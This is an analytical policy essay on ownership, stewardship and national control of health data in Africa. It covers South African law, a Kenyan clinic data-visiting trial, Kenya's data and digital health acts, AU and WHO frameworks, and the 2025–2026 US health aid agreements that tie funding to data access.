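Thaldar argues that a hospital or university can own a file of health data as private property, even though nobody owns the information in general. He compares information to water. Nobody owns the ocean, but someone who fills a bottle from it can own the water in the bottle. Under South African common law, the rules that courts have developed over time, a thing can be property if it exists outside the human body, is useful and valuable, and people can control it. An X-ray file meets these conditions, but the fact that a woman had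 pneumonia does not, because her family and doctor know it too and nobody can control what they remember.

In Thaldar's account, a new file belongs to nobody until someone takes control of it and intends to own it. That will usually be the hospital or laboratory, although a contract can name someone else. Patients keep their POPIA rights, which override the owner's because legislation overrides common law. *The multidimensional legal nature of personal genomic sequence data* (Thaldar, Townsend and colleagues, 2022) adds that patients in genetic research may be unable to become owners even by contract, because South Africa's National Health Act makes it a crime to accept a reward for donating tissue, and ownership of the resulting data might count as a reward. *Who would own the HeLa cell line* (Thaldar, 2023) similarly concludes that the research institution would own cells grown from a patient's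 tissue, even if it had made an honest but serious mistake in obtaining consent.

South African courts have not settled who owns personal data. In a 2017 case about welfare payments, the campaign group Black Sash asked the Constitutional Court to declare that the state welfare agency owned the recipients' personal data, which a private payment company held. The Information Regulator, which enforces POPIA, replied that the recipients owned the data and could never lose that ownership. Black Sash dropped the request, so the court did not rule on it. Thaldar thinks the regulator confused the effects of ownership with its cause, since a person can have the right to use a car without owning it, for example by renting it.

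In 2020 the High Court in Johannesburg treated health details collected by a wellness programme as the programme's confidential property. It also held that members could share their status level in the programme with a rival insurer, because they had paid for it. In 2023 the same court refused to make journalists return leaked business files, relying on a 1993 ruling that information is not property. Thaldar considers the 1993 ruling out of date. None of the three cases concerned research data.

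Naidoo (2024), in *The open ontology and information society*, rejects the whole argument. Naidoo argues that the common law requires physical control of a physical thing, and a disk is physical but the data on it is not. Naidoo adds that patents and copyright exist because ordinary property law does not cover ideas and knowledge, so people who produce data should get recognition and limited legal rights. Naidoo also objects that Thaldar and colleagues promised to describe the law as it stands, but then suggested that the rule on physical control was outdated and that passwords or encryption keys should be enough. That criticism is fair, since they were proposing a change in the law. But Naidoo's rule is hard to reconcile with a South African decision that people can steal digital money, or with a 2020 statute under which theft can include things with no physical form.

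South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council also took a side in its 2024 guidelines, which bind all health research on people in the country. They state that nobody can privately own human samples or data. In *Why the South African National Health Research Ethics Council is wrong*, Thaldar, Maboea and Gooden say this conflicts with the rules of the country's council for health professionals and with university policies. Thaldar appealed to the health minister and has argued that the appeal suspends the passage. The May 2026 version of the health department's *South African Ethics in Health Research Guidelines* (2024) lists no changes on ownership.

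Thaldar, Maboea and Gooden fear that foreign partners could exploit South African universities if the universities don't own their data. Ownership would help most when someone takes a file without permission, because an owner can make a claim against whoever holds it, whereas a contract binds only the people who signed it. It would help less when a university knowingly sends a copy abroad. The university's protection would then depend on the agreement, which may let the foreign partner own its copy.

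Private ownership would do less for patients. A patient's POPIA rights limit the hospital's ownership of her X-ray only while the image identifies her, so the hospital could remove that limit by de-identifying the file. Thaldar (2024), in *Data governance in African health research*, adds that whether data are personal information can depend on who holds them. If the hospital replaces names with codes and keeps the list that links them, the images are still personal information when the hospital holds them, but not when a company without access to the list does. The patient could then object to the hospital but would have no POPIA rights against the company.

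### Keeping records in the clinic

A project in Kenya tried to give clinics the power to use their data and exclude others from it, without waiting for courts to decide who owns it. *Introducing Data Sovereignty Over Patient Data* (Nalugala, Purnama Jati et al., 2025) describes the trial, which ran in 2021 and 2022 at four sites in and around Nairobi: Pumwani, a large public maternity hospital; Zambezi, a private hospital; Beacon of Hope, a private facility; and the Kenya Medical Research Institute. Tangaza University in Nairobi led the Kenyan work for VODAN-Africa, a research network that formed during the COVID-19 pandemic and has close links with Leiden University in the Netherlands.

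Each site received a computer, software and training for its data clerks. A clerk enters a patient's details once, and the software stores them on site as three-part statements, such as "patient 12, has diagnosis, malaria". The sites use shared terms, so a computer can recognise the same diagnosis at every site. The software also publishes a catalogue of the kinds of data a site holds, but not the records themselves.

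A researcher elsewhere who wants to know how many pregnant women had malaria sends that question to the site's computer. If the site has given permission, the computer counts the matching records and returns only the total. The network calls this "data visiting" because the question is sent to the records, which stay at the site. The same records also feed charts for the site's staff, a disease surveillance dashboard and the totals for the national system. Written agreements listed the calculations outsiders could run, and the project's coordinator had to ask the site for permission to run anything else.

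All four sites got the system working. The Kenyan technical team examined it and concluded that patient data stayed in the building and that the system had no hidden way in. By the end of 2022, the network had reached 88 facilities in eight African countries, 74 of which were producing data. Hospital directors in Kenya welcomed the project, and several participants said it had made them realise how little control they had over their patients' data.

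The trial shows that a clinic with modest equipment can store its data and answer outside questions, but there is little evidence for anything further. The people who built and ran the system also evaluated it, mostly through discussions and interviews. Nalugala and colleagues give no figures for cost, errors, staff time or patients' health, and they do not report whether the sites still used the system after the project ended.

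Participants harshly criticized DHIS2, saying that its totals gave doctors little information about individual patients and that most of the analysis was done at higher levels of the health system. These complaints fit what DHIS2 was mainly designed to do. Some participants also believed that it sent patient data abroad for analysis, but the chapter offers no evidence of this.

Keeping the records in the clinic does not give patients control over them. Nalugala and colleagues write that ownership should ultimately rest with the patient and the facility, yet no patients were party to the agreements, which were between the facilities, the Nairobi health authorities and the project. Keeping records in place can also hurt patients who move. The chapter cites earlier research on Kenya's borders with Uganda and Tanzania, where clinics lost track of people on HIV treatment because they could not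 share records. A doctor treating such a patient needs the individual record, which aggregate totals cannot replace.

Naidoo, who denies that anyone can own data, also recommends sending algorithms to the data. The company in the X-ray example could train its model inside the hospital without removing the images. Because the model itself would leave, the hospital would still need an agreement about who may use it and who profits.

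### The argument for community ownership

A clinic's control of health data does little for people the data describes who have never been its patients. The case for community ownership starts with them.

1. Some health data describes a group as well as the individuals in it.
2. People can use that data in ways that help or harm members who never supplied any.
3. Members should have a say in decisions that affect them in this way.
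4. Individual rights do not give them that say.
5. The group has, or can create, a body that speaks for its members.
6. The group's say is secure only if it can refuse users and claim a share of the gains, so it should own the data.

The claims about groups and harm are strong. A person's genome reveals something about her relatives and her ethnic group, and a study of a few hundred people can lead others to associate a disease with an entire ethnic group. Individual rights leave a gap here because one person cannot consent on behalf of her relatives. Thaldar and colleagues, who favour private ownership, accept that POPIA protects only the individual, and they leave open whether families or communities should have rights of their own.

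Finding a body to speak for the group is harder. It is easiest where a people already has a recognised government, as many indigenous nations in North America do. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* (Kabata, 2024) draws on experience in Canada and the United States for lessons that indigenous groups in Africa could use. Scattered patients with HIV have no such government, and in a village the chief may not speak for young women who use the family planning clinic.

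The case for community control is weakest where it moves from having a say over data to owning it. In *Regulating human genomic research in Africa*, Kabata and Thaldar (2023) object to "genomic sovereignty", the idea that a nation or people should own and control its members' genetic data. They argue that treating a person's genetic data as a natural resource, like a mineral, can offend that person's dignity, and that privacy rights belong to individuals. If a community's council owned its members' data, it could stop a woman with a rare disease from giving hers to a study she wants to support.

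Supporters of community ownership can fairly reply that a say without the power to refuse may change nothing, because researchers can consult a community and then carry on as planned. Kabata and Thaldar's objection is also much weaker when the data comes from thousands of people and no individual controls it anyway. These points support a community's right to refuse some uses of pooled data about it, but a community can have that right without owning the data. They do not show that the community should own each member's record or be able to sell it.

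### Stewardship, and dropping the word "own"

Stewardship is the main alternative to ownership. A steward has a duty to look after data and decide on its use for the benefit of others, without owning it. An owner may sell a set of X-rays because the hospital needs a generator, but a steward would have to show that the sale was good for the patients, or for people like them.

South Africa's ethics council proposed "data stewards" in a draft standard agreement for sending samples and data between institutions. *Forcing a square into a circle* (Esselaar et al., 2024) argues that the council should recognise that local institutions own the data they collect. It also argues that requiring stewards to protect de-identified data makes no sense, since POPIA does not cover it. But patients lose their legal rights over data once it is de-identified, so the steward's duty may be the only protection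 they have left.

Stewardship is hard to enforce. Anyone can claim to be a steward, as ICF does for the Demographic and Health Surveys, without a governing body to hold them to that duty. A data trust, in which trustees manage rights over data for named beneficiaries, is one attempt to make the duty enforceable. Drafters also have to choose their words carefully. Thaldar and colleagues warn that a South African court could hold a "custodian" liable for losing data even without fault, and that a contract for "safekeeping" would make it unlawful for a research institution to use the data at all.

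If campaigners stop saying "own", they lose a word that everyone understands and a plain claim to a share of the profits. A university may lose a remedy against strangers who take its files. But campaigners no longer have to pick one owner for a record that concerns several people, and a poor clinic or community cannot sign away its rights for good in a single sale. Campaigners also stop promising patients a kind of control that is impossible when records can be copied.

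A policy or contract can also grant many of the powers of ownership without using the word. In a 2022 policy, China's government avoided "ownership" and created separate rights to hold data, to use it and to manage it for profit, with privacy rights taking priority. Thaldar regards these as practically identical to some of the rights in the traditional bundle. A contract for the X-rays could similarly let the hospital keep the images and refuse new uses, let the company train its model on the hospital's computers, credit the radiologists, and give the hospital free use of the finished model.

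## National control of health data

A contract over a hospital's X-rays protects the hospital only if a court can enforce it. When a company abroad breaks the contract, the hospital needs a state that can summon the company, cut off its access or press a foreign government to act. African governments increasingly call this power data sovereignty, the effective power of a state or a people to decide how others access, use, store and reuse data about them. A government with the legal right to decide does not have effective power if it lacks the passwords, staff or money to carry out its decisions.

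### Sovereignty, ownership, privacy and localisation

Munga and Mosero distinguish sovereignty over data from where the data is stored and who formally owns it. A government can own data without controlling it, as the Demographic and Health Surveys showed. It can also have sovereignty over data it does not own. For example, Kenya's government does not need to own a private hospital's files to forbid the hospital from sending them abroad.

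Privacy protects patients, including from their own government. A state can have sovereignty over health data while its patients have little privacy, for example if ministry officials can open any patient's file without giving a reason. A foreign database might also keep patients' identities secure enough that none are harmed, while their country has no say in how researchers use the records.

Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country. It is easier to check than sovereignty, because an inspector can visit a data centre and find the server. It also puts the server within reach of local courts, although the server may still have a foreign administrator.

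The American firm Palladium keeps Kenya's HIV records on Amazon equipment inside the country. Whether the state controls them depends on who creates the user accounts, who holds the encryption keys and who could keep the software running if Palladium left. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that a US company controls, even if the data is stored abroad. If the health ministry alone held the keys, the company could hand over only encrypted data.

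A ministry could rent a server in Frankfurt, keep the only encryption keys and hold a backup in Nairobi. This would break a strict localisation rule, but it might give the ministry more control than a local server that only foreign contractors know how to repair.

The definition also does not specify whose power counts. Transform Health, a coalition that campaigns for better rules on health data, includes consent and benefit for both countries and the communities that supply the data, but most laws and agreements on the subject let governments decide.

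### Kenya's rules

Kenya's Data Protection Act took effect in November 2019. Its definition of health data, reprinted in Transform Health Kenya's *Kenya's Digital Health Act & Data Protection Act* (2026), includes anything that links a person to a particular health service, so a list of people who attended an HIV clinic is health data even if it contains no test results. The Act also distinguishes the data controller, who decides why and how to process data, from the data processor, who works on the controller's behalf. A foreign firm that runs a server for the ministry would normally be a processor, with no right to use the records for its own purposes.

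The Act classifies health data as sensitive, so sending it abroad requires the patient's consent and confirmation that suitable safeguards are in place. According to Munga and Mosero, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner usually oversees such transfers.

The localisation rule is in Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022), which took effect in January 2022. *A note on the Data Protection (General) Regulations*, by the law firm Vellum, explains that holders of certain kinds of data must process it through a server and data centre in Kenya and store at least one working copy there. Munga and Mosero write that this covers data from primary and secondary health care, unless Kenya has a reciprocal agreement with the other country. Kenya would therefore still have its data if a foreign host shut down. The rule does not forbid copies abroad, which the rules on transfers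 govern.

Under Kenya's *Digital Health Act* (Kenya Law, 2023), health data is "a strategic national asset" and a new state body, the Digital Health Agency, is the custodian of all of it. The health minister must set up a national data bank for the data that clinics submit, and the counties must set up their own. Anyone who steals, loses or tampers with health data can face a fine of up to a million shillings, 15 years in prison, or both. A million shillings is under $10,000, which is little money for a large foreign company, and the threat of prison deters only people the Kenyan police can reach.

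Munga and Mosero read the Act as requiring storage in Kenya. Their reading deserves weight because Mosero was Kenya's deputy data commissioner and contributed to the law, but no clause explicitly requires servers to be in the country. The firmest limit is section 47, which allows people to share personal health information with anyone outside Kenya only for "health tourism", in which a patient crosses a border for treatment.

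That strict limit conflicts with other parts of the Act. Section 41 allows licensed foreign facilities to offer online health services in Kenya, but a doctor in London cannot advise a patient in Kisumu without seeing some of her health information. Section 46 sets conditions for sending specimens and medical images abroad for research, including notice to the minister and a report on the findings, although research is not health tourism. A court could probably reconcile these clauses by reading section 47 narrowly. Until one does, a cautious hospital has reason to refuse requests that the drafters may have meant to allow.

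The Act is also unclear about the data that AI developers usually want. It classifies de-identified records and aggregate totals separately from sensitive personal data, and section 47 mentions only "personal health information". District totals can presumably leave the country. It is less clear whether a set of 600,000 individual records without names can, because each record still describes one person's health.

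The legal status of Kenya's Digital Health Act has been in doubt. The Star's *Country's digital health platforms failing patients* (2025) reported that a court had declared the Act unconstitutional in a case that began in 2023, but officials and lawyers still treated it as in force in 2026. Clyde & Co's *Health Data Protection in Kenya* (2026), for example, advises insurers on how to comply with it.

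### Enforcement and the Worldcoin case

The best-known test of Kenya's data laws came from outside health care. Worldcoin, a digital identity project linked to OpenAI head Sam Altman, used a device called the Orb to collect biometric data (identifying physical features, such as iris patterns) from around 300,000 Kenyans. Kenya suspended the project in 2023. In 2025 a Kenyan court ruled that Worldcoin had broken the Data Protection Act, barred it from collecting or processing biometric data in the country, and ordered it to delete what it had already collected.

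The case shows that a Kenyan court will apply the 2019 Act to a well-funded foreign company, but the process can be slow. Some 300,000 people had given their data before the suspension, and the judgment took about two more years. Deletion is also hard to check from outside, because a regulator can inspect the servers it knows about but cannot prove that no other copy exists.

Kenya could enforce its law against Worldcoin more easily than against a health donor. Worldcoin needed equipment and customers in the country, so the government could stop its work there, and no Kenyan clinic depended on it for medicines. A ministry that enforced the same law against the organisation paying for its HIV drugs would risk losing that funding.

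Ordinary enforcement has also grown. Clyde & Co report that by March 2026 the data protection office had handled more than 9,000 complaints and ordered compensation in 184 cases, about one in 50. The share may be low because most complaints were weak, because the office settled many of them informally, or because it rarely orders anyone to pay. The figures cover every kind of data, so they show little about how well the office protects patients.

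### What the African Union has agreed

The African Union (AU) has one binding treaty on the subject, the 2014 Malabo Convention on cyber security and personal data protection. It took effect in June 2023, after the fifteenth country ratified it, and binds only the countries that have ratified it. They must have a data protection law and an independent authority to enforce it. The convention also restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the AU that do not protect it adequately, unless the national authority approves the transfer.

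The AU Data Policy Framework of 2022 is not a treaty, so governments are not legally bound to follow it. Forslund, Wanyee and colleagues, who work for health and digital policy organisations, explain in a 2024 statement that the framework recommends separate rules for each sector and treats health data as a category that needs stronger protection.

Africa CDC, the AU's public health agency, has two newer instruments, a Data Sharing Agreement and a Central Data Repository. Under the agreement, governments send data to the repository, which is meant to give early warning of epidemics. At their February 2026 summit, African leaders "encouraged" countries to sign the agreement and connect to the repository, according to Africa CDC (2026). A government can therefore decline to sign. Once it has sent data, however, Africa CDC runs the repository that holds the copy, and the government's control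 over that copy depends on the terms it signed.

The other instrument is the African Continental Health Data Governance Framework, which is meant to guide national laws and make it safer to share data across borders. Member states validated it in October 2026, according to an Africa CDC release dated 22 October, *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (allAfrica, 2026). Validation means that the states agreed on the content, subject to amendments that Africa CDC has yet to incorporate. The AU's decision-making bodies are expected to consider it in 2027. Even if they adopt it, each country will have to apply it through its own laws and institutions.

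The timetable has slipped repeatedly. The 2024 statement urged leaders to endorse a common African position in 2025. In July 2025, Africa CDC planned to submit a framework to the AU summit of February 2026, according to allAfrica's *Africa Sets Course to Strengthen and Harmonise Health Data Governance*. The delay may have improved the text, since countries used the consultations to compare it with their own laws. But the countries that signed health agreements with the United States around the turn of 2026 had no common African rules to cite.

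The framework proposes a federated approach, in which countries share information without giving up oversight of their national systems. They could do this through data visiting, the method the Nairobi clinics tried. Uganda, for example, could ask Kenya's system for a weekly count of fever cases near the border. Africa CDC is promoting both data visiting and sending copies to a central repository, and it will have to decide which data to share by each method.

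### The WHO's data hub and the Nairobi Agenda

The WHO launched its Regional Health Data Hub in Addis Ababa on 27 August 2026 for the 47 countries in its African Region. The hub combines figures that programmes used to keep separately. A ministry that wants to reduce maternal deaths can look at antenatal visits, emergency care, staffing and medicine supplies together. allAfrica's *WHO Launches Africa Health Data Hub for 47 Countries* (2026) adds that the system's value will depend on the quality and frequency of countries' data.

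In its launch announcement, *World Health Organization (WHO) launches Africa regional health data hub*, the WHO Regional Office for Africa promises that countries keep "full ownership of their information". The announcement also lists researchers and development partners among the users. Wide access to totals and rates, which seem to make up most of the hub's content, is not a problem. But the promise of ownership leaves it largely unclear whether a ministry could withdraw a dataset or refuse a particular user.

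The WHO holds some of the control. According to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Progress report on the Framework for integrating country and regional health data* (2025), the WHO hosts the first version of the data hub on a cloud platform and draws on databases that the regional office already holds. The office asks each country to sign a data sharing agreement so that its own system can feed the hub automatically. The office's *Framework for integrating country and regional health data in the African Region* (2024), which African health ministers approved, sets 2027 as the date for the final governance rules and 2030 for connecting every country. The hub therefore opened to users before the rules on access were finished.

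Ministries have more say here than they had over the American survey contract. African governments sit on the committee that adopted the plan, and they can withhold national data by not signing. A small country that needs the WHO's technical help might find it hard to refuse.

The WHO then convened the first Africa Health Data Forum in Nairobi from 10 to 12 November. It said beforehand that it wanted to match countries' needs with help rather than produce more recommendations (allAfrica, *WHO Convenes First Africa Health Data Forum in Nairobi*, 2026). The forum produced the Nairobi Agenda. *Données de santé : 51 pays africains adoptent l'Agenda de Nairobi* (Ndong, 2026) describes it as a roadmap, adopted by 51 countries, for turning scattered information systems into tools that guide decisions and prevent avoidable deaths. Because the roadmap is a political commitment, national laws and existing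 agreements still determine who controls the data.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|
| Malabo Convention | Binds countries that ratified it | Each state, supervised by its own data authority |
| AU Data Policy Framework | Recommendations | Each state |
| Africa CDC Data Sharing Agreement | Applies to countries that sign | The state until it sends data; Africa CDC then runs the repository |
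| Continental Health Data Governance Framework | None until the AU adopts it; then guides national law | Each state, with federated sharing |
| WHO Regional Health Data Hub | Separate agreements with each country; common rules due in 2027 | The state chooses what to send; the WHO runs the platform |
| Nairobi Agenda | Political commitment | Unchanged |

### Whether state control protects people

Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, said that the continental framework "puts governments in the lead". This benefits patients only if their governments use that power well.

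A government can misuse the data. In a country that criminalises sex between men, police could use HIV records in a national data bank to look for gay men, instead of having to search clinics one by one. Kenya's Digital Health Act allows officials to disclose sensitive data from the national system when another law authorises it or a court orders it, and the Data Protection Act exempts processing that is necessary for national security or the public interest. The system must keep records for at least 20 years, so patients have to trust several later governments as well as the current one.

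A government can also sell access. The Kenyan Act bans the release of personal health information from the data banks for market research, but allows research and innovation and lets the Digital Health Agency collect fees for its services. The agency could presumably charge a company to study de-identified records. The money would go into the agency's own funds, and the Act does not reserve a share for the patients or clinics that supplied the data.

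Minorities may have little influence over the agency. Its board has nine members besides the chief executive. The president appoints the chair, three members are senior civil servants or their representatives, the health minister picks one from the private sector, and the county governors' council nominates three. The ninth is the Data Commissioner or a representative. No seat is reserved for patients, although the private-sector and county appointments must give minorities and marginalised groups an equal chance. The Data Commissioner's seat brings privacy expertise, but the commissioner may have to judge complaints about an agency he or she helps to run.

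A government may not want to count some people. A ministry in a country that jails gay men has little reason to record how many of them it reaches with HIV prevention. PEPFAR no longer counts them either, so they cannot rely on a foreign funder to do it.

A careful government may never exploit these openings in the law. Supporters of sovereignty also argue, with good reason, that only states can bind foreign powers. A patients' association cannot ratify a treaty, fine a company or order it to delete its files. When Zimbabwe rejected a health agreement with the United States over data sharing, it used a power that no village or clinic has. If African states gave up control of health data because some of them might abuse it, much of that control would pass to foreign governments and companies, over which African patients have no vote.

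The reply shows that people need a state on their side, but it does not show that every state will protect them. Judges suspended Kenya's agreement with the United States after a petitioner sued the government. A court also issued the Worldcoin order. In both cases, Kenyans relied on institutions that could overrule the executive. Where courts are weak or the data authority takes orders from ministers, moving records from a foreign server to a national one may leave patients no safer and might leave dissidents worse off. Community models try to fill this gap by letting the people described by the data help decide how it is used, but these models also need courts that will uphold their rules.

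### What localisation costs

A secure data centre needs reliable power, cooling, a backup site and staff who can respond to an attack at night. Kenya's health information regulations define a security operations centre as technology, tools and a team of experts who watch for threats and respond to them (Parliament of Kenya, 2025). Some of the costs of running a centre barely depend on a country's size. If a basic centre cost the same everywhere, a country of two million people would pay 25 times as much per person as a country of 50 million. Safaricom's planned investment in Kenya's health information exchange covers much more than storage, but few ministries could raise even a small part of that amount.

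African countries may be shorter of skilled staff than of servers. allAfrica's *WHO Flags Dangerous Blind Spots in Africa's Health Data* (2026) summarises a WHO assessment of 40 African countries, which found too little funding, too few trained professionals and limited capacity to analyse and check data. Of the region's 47 countries, 43 have digital platforms for routine health data, but fewer than half of the countries assessed report at least 80% of deaths to the authorities. A government cannot control data that nobody has recorded, and spending scarce money on a server hall could delay death registration in the countries below that level.

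Limits on transfers would affect researchers most. If a disorder affects one newborn in 50,000, a country with 500,000 births a year would see about ten cases a year, too few to learn much from, but ten such countries would see a hundred. Under strict localisation, researchers couldn't study those cases together unless each country could answer questions from the others about its data. Few certified repositories are in Africa, so a ban on foreign deposits could also leave genome data on a university's hard drives, with nobody to maintain it after the grant ends.

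Patients also cross borders. A Kenyan woman with HIV who finds work in Kampala needs a Ugandan clinic to see her treatment history. Section 47 of the Digital Health Act allows the transfer if she travelled for treatment, which doesn't cover her because she travelled for a job. She could carry a copy of her record, which the Act entitles her to request in writing, but that is a clumsy way to keep someone on daily medication.

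Localisation still makes sense for patient records, because clinics need them every day and a working copy in the country is worth paying for. The case is much weaker for de-identified research data, which few clinics need at short notice and which gains most from being combined with other countries' data. Rules about who holds the encryption keys and who approves each use of research data would protect national control better than rules about where it is stored.

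Federated sharing could avoid some of the conflict between national control and research, but each participating country must keep a server running, use the same disease codes and have staff who can judge whether a question is safe to answer. In July 2025, the WHO Regional Office for Africa reported that some of the systems it was trying to connect were so incompatible that staff still had to upload their data by hand.

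## Health aid tied to data: the United States agreements

A government's power to refuse requests for its data depends partly on what it would lose by refusing. Since December 2025, the United States has signed health agreements that tie aid to data access. Washington pays for HIV drugs, malaria nets and health workers for up to five years. In return, the partner government raises its own health spending and gives American officials access to health data. Many partners also promise samples of pathogens, such as viruses and bacteria that cause disease.

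The agreements replace much of the aid that went through USAID until the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025. They carry out the State Department's America First Global Health Strategy of September 2025, which requires aid to directly benefit Americans. Kenya signed first, on 4 December 2025. By October 2026, *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, a list maintained by the American advocacy group Public Citizen, included 36 countries, 25 of them in Africa.

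### The standard terms

The State Department negotiates from a template. As Munga and Mosero describe it, during the 2026 fiscal year the United States keeps paying in full for the drugs, tests and frontline health workers it already supports. It then shifts these costs to the partner government at a pace that depends on the country's income.

The partner must also increase its own health spending, which the agreements call co-investment, and meet targets such as the number of people on HIV treatment. If it falls short, the United States may reduce or stop the money. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) compares seven of the texts and concludes that none adequately protects patients against a sudden cut. The United States commits only to try to give notice, of a year in Nigeria's agreement and 180 days in those of Ethiopia,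 Rwanda and Mozambique. Uganda negotiated the firmest terms, which require both governments to look for the cause of a shortfall and try to fix it, and make a cut a last resort.

Audits let the United States check what it pays for. Six of the seven agreements let auditors examine up to 5% of a country's health facilities, laboratories or programmes, while Mozambique's sets the limit at 4%. Auditors also check compliance with the Helms Amendment, which bars the use of US aid to pay for abortion as a method of family planning. Uganda's agreement allows unannounced visits for this purpose. Human Rights Watch fears that clinics will turn away women who are entitled to an abortion rather than risk the country's HIV money.

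Separate agreements cover data and specimens. The State Department's initial template for data sharing ran for 25 years, although the aid lasts five years at most. Bass reports in *US Demands Log-In Credentials for Other Countries' Health Data Systems* that the template also kept American access open for ten years after a country cancelled, and applied only US law. According to Medical Brief, the reasons given in the template agreements for the 25 years include accountability to Congress for the money it spends.

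Under the specimen template, a country sends samples and genetic sequences of new epidemic threats when the United States asks. The US government may pass them to as many as ten American companies or laboratories outside government. If one of them develops a vaccine or drug "primarily" from those samples, the US government will "prioritize" the country's request for it after meeting American needs. Because developers often combine material from several places, the word "primarily" could exclude a country whose samples contributed.

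Most of the final data terms are not public. The State Department has published several of the main agreements and some sample agreements, but no data agreements. Two signed data agreements have come to light. Kenya published its own, and ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reviewed Uganda's. The State Department told ProPublica that it was protecting sensitive negotiations and would release the agreements once it had finished negotiating with every country.

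### Who would pay what in Kenya

In their Cooperation Framework, the U.S. and Kenyan governments planned for the United States to provide about $1.6 billion over five years and for Kenya to add about $850 million from its own budget. The American share would shrink every year while Kenya's grew.

| Year | American funding | Rise in Kenya's own health spending above the 2025 level |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $414 million | None |
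| 2027 | $388 million | 10 billion shillings (about $77 million) |
| 2028 | $341 million | 20 billion shillings (about $155 million) |
| 2029 | $326 million | 35 billion shillings (about $271 million) |
| 2030 | $161 million | 50 billion shillings (about $386 million) |

Not all of the American money would reach clinics. About $239 million is for programme management. The largest item, about $748 million, is for "strategic interventions", a broad category that includes training and laboratory upgrades.

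The handover would be hard for Kenya. American money was to pay for 28,668 frontline health workers in 2026, and Kenya planned to put 13,293 on its own payroll in 2028. Existing government staff would take over much of the work of the rest, who include mentor mothers (women with HIV who support pregnant patients). If Kenya missed its own contribution, the United States planned to cut its funding by the same amount, so a Kenyan budget crisis could reduce clinics' funding from both governments.

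The framework also sets aside $175 million for data systems. Most of it would go to systems that the Kenyan state runs, above all TaifaCare, a record system for hospitals and clinics. Kenya had installed TaifaCare in 1,500 public facilities when it signed the framework and planned to reach 8,000 public and church-run ones by 2028. The record systems that the United States had supported, including KenyaEMR, would move to the Digital Health Agency, and Kenya would pay the running costs that American money did not cover.

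In one respect, the framework gives Kenya more control than it had before. Washington could take DATIM, PEPFAR's database, offline without Kenya's agreement. Under the framework, Kenya would own the main systems and American officials would read data from them. But DATIM held figures only on programmes that PEPFAR supported. TaifaCare is meant to cover all patients at public clinics, including those whose treatment receives no American funding, so it matters a great deal which parts of it American officials could access.

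### What American officials could see

The separate Data Sharing Agreement runs for seven years. Kenya's health ministry published it on 8 December 2025, after a whistleblower's post about a draft caused an outcry. The text does not specify which systems the Americans could enter. The two governments were to draw up a list of "Covered Data Systems" later, with the data, authorised users and type of access for each. Munga and Mosero read the agreement as reaching surveillance systems, electronic medical records and software that tracks medicine stocks, but the published text is not enough to confirm this.

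Kenya would provide aggregate data from dashboards and reporting tools, and login details "where appropriate", according to People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7-year data sharing agreement*. A dashboard login might show that a county carried out 4,000 HIV tests in March, while a login to KenyaEMR could show who took them. Kenya promised not to hand over individual records "to the maximum extent practical", which allows exceptions and does not specify who decides what is practical.

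Kenyan officials added to the confusion by using "aggregate" and "de-identified" as if they meant the same thing. Ouma Oluga, the senior civil servant responsible for medical services, said that the data was aggregate and then that it was de-identified. Of the two, only de-identified data holds a record for each patient.

Oluga also described safeguards, Kahenda reported in *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal* (2025). American officials would have to request data and state a purpose, and both the Digital Health Agency and the Data Commissioner would have to approve. He said the agreement outlasted the funding by two years to leave time for audits, and that Kenya could restrict access if the United States cut its funding.

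An American official is most likely to see an individual record during an audit. If a clinic reports 212 women on HIV treatment, an auditor has to check that number against the register or the patients' files, because a dashboard only repeats it. Under the framework, information shared for audits is subject to Kenyan law and the Data Commissioner's agreement, but auditors are not required to work from records without names.

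The agreements appear to place only weak limits on secondary use of data, and commentators disagree about whether they limit it at all. Paragraph 11 of the framework provides that neither government should give information to a third party, or use it for another purpose, without the other's written consent, but it exempts contractors and anything that the law requires. The data agreement also limits the United States to the activities and targets in the framework. However, paragraph 19 provides that the framework creates no legal rights or obligations. Munga and Mosero argue that the agreements contain no binding restrictions on secondary use and no clear limits on passing data to others. Maleche and colleagues add that Kenya has no evident means of checking what American agencies do with the data, so compliance would rest largely on trust.

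Neither agreement mentions AI training by the United States. Shirley Genga, a legal researcher, argues in JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026) that this is a serious gap, because a model can retain what it has learned after access to the data ends. A company that trained a commercial product on Kenyan data would probably breach the limits on how the data may be used. It is less clear whether a contractor could train a model to predict malaria outbreaks, because the framework includes plans for AI disease surveillance tools and could be read to permit it. Any benefits from insights in the data would need a further agreement.

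*US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (African Business, 2026) links the deals to an American effort to obtain training data for AI companies. The Kenyan texts offer little evidence that this is a main purpose. Aggregate data can help forecast outbreaks or drug demand, but it could not have trained the model that predicts which Kenyan patients will stop HIV treatment. The concern would be much stronger if individual records left Kenya under the "practical" exception, or if other countries' unpublished agreements had looser terms.

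### Whether Kenya agreed to share specimens

Jerving's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* (2025) quotes Oluga as saying, "We did not negotiate a specimen-sharing agreement." He added that the Americans had wanted one and Kenya refused. Munga and Mosero nevertheless interpret the Kenyan deal as giving foreign access to biological materials. Kenyan civil society groups also list specimen collection among the deal's subjects in *Joint CSO Advocacy on Kenya USA Health Framework* (2025), published by KELIN, a Kenyan legal organisation that works on HIV.

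The text mostly supports the ministry on physical samples. Under paragraph 8, the two governments will continue to test specimens, including by genetic sequencing, and to share data on the pathogens they find, subject to Kenyan law. The paragraph does not require Kenya to send blood samples or live viruses to the United States. Human Rights Watch found commitments to share specimens in the agreements with Rwanda, Ethiopia, Uganda, Nigeria and Mozambique, but did not list Kenya's.

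The critics are right that the agreement covers pathogen data. Kenya agreed to share much of what a laboratory would learn from its samples, and a genetic sequence can be almost as useful as the sample because scientists can use it to design a test or begin work on a vaccine without handling the virus. Kenya has kept the samples themselves for now, but paragraph 15 allows a later "specimen testing agreement".

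### The American case

A State Department spokesman told ProPublica that the agreements cover only the kinds of aggregate and de-identified data that countries had shared for years in the fight against HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, and that the United States receives no information that identifies anyone. Another official said that Kenya's government owns the data and that Kenyan privacy law protects it, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025).

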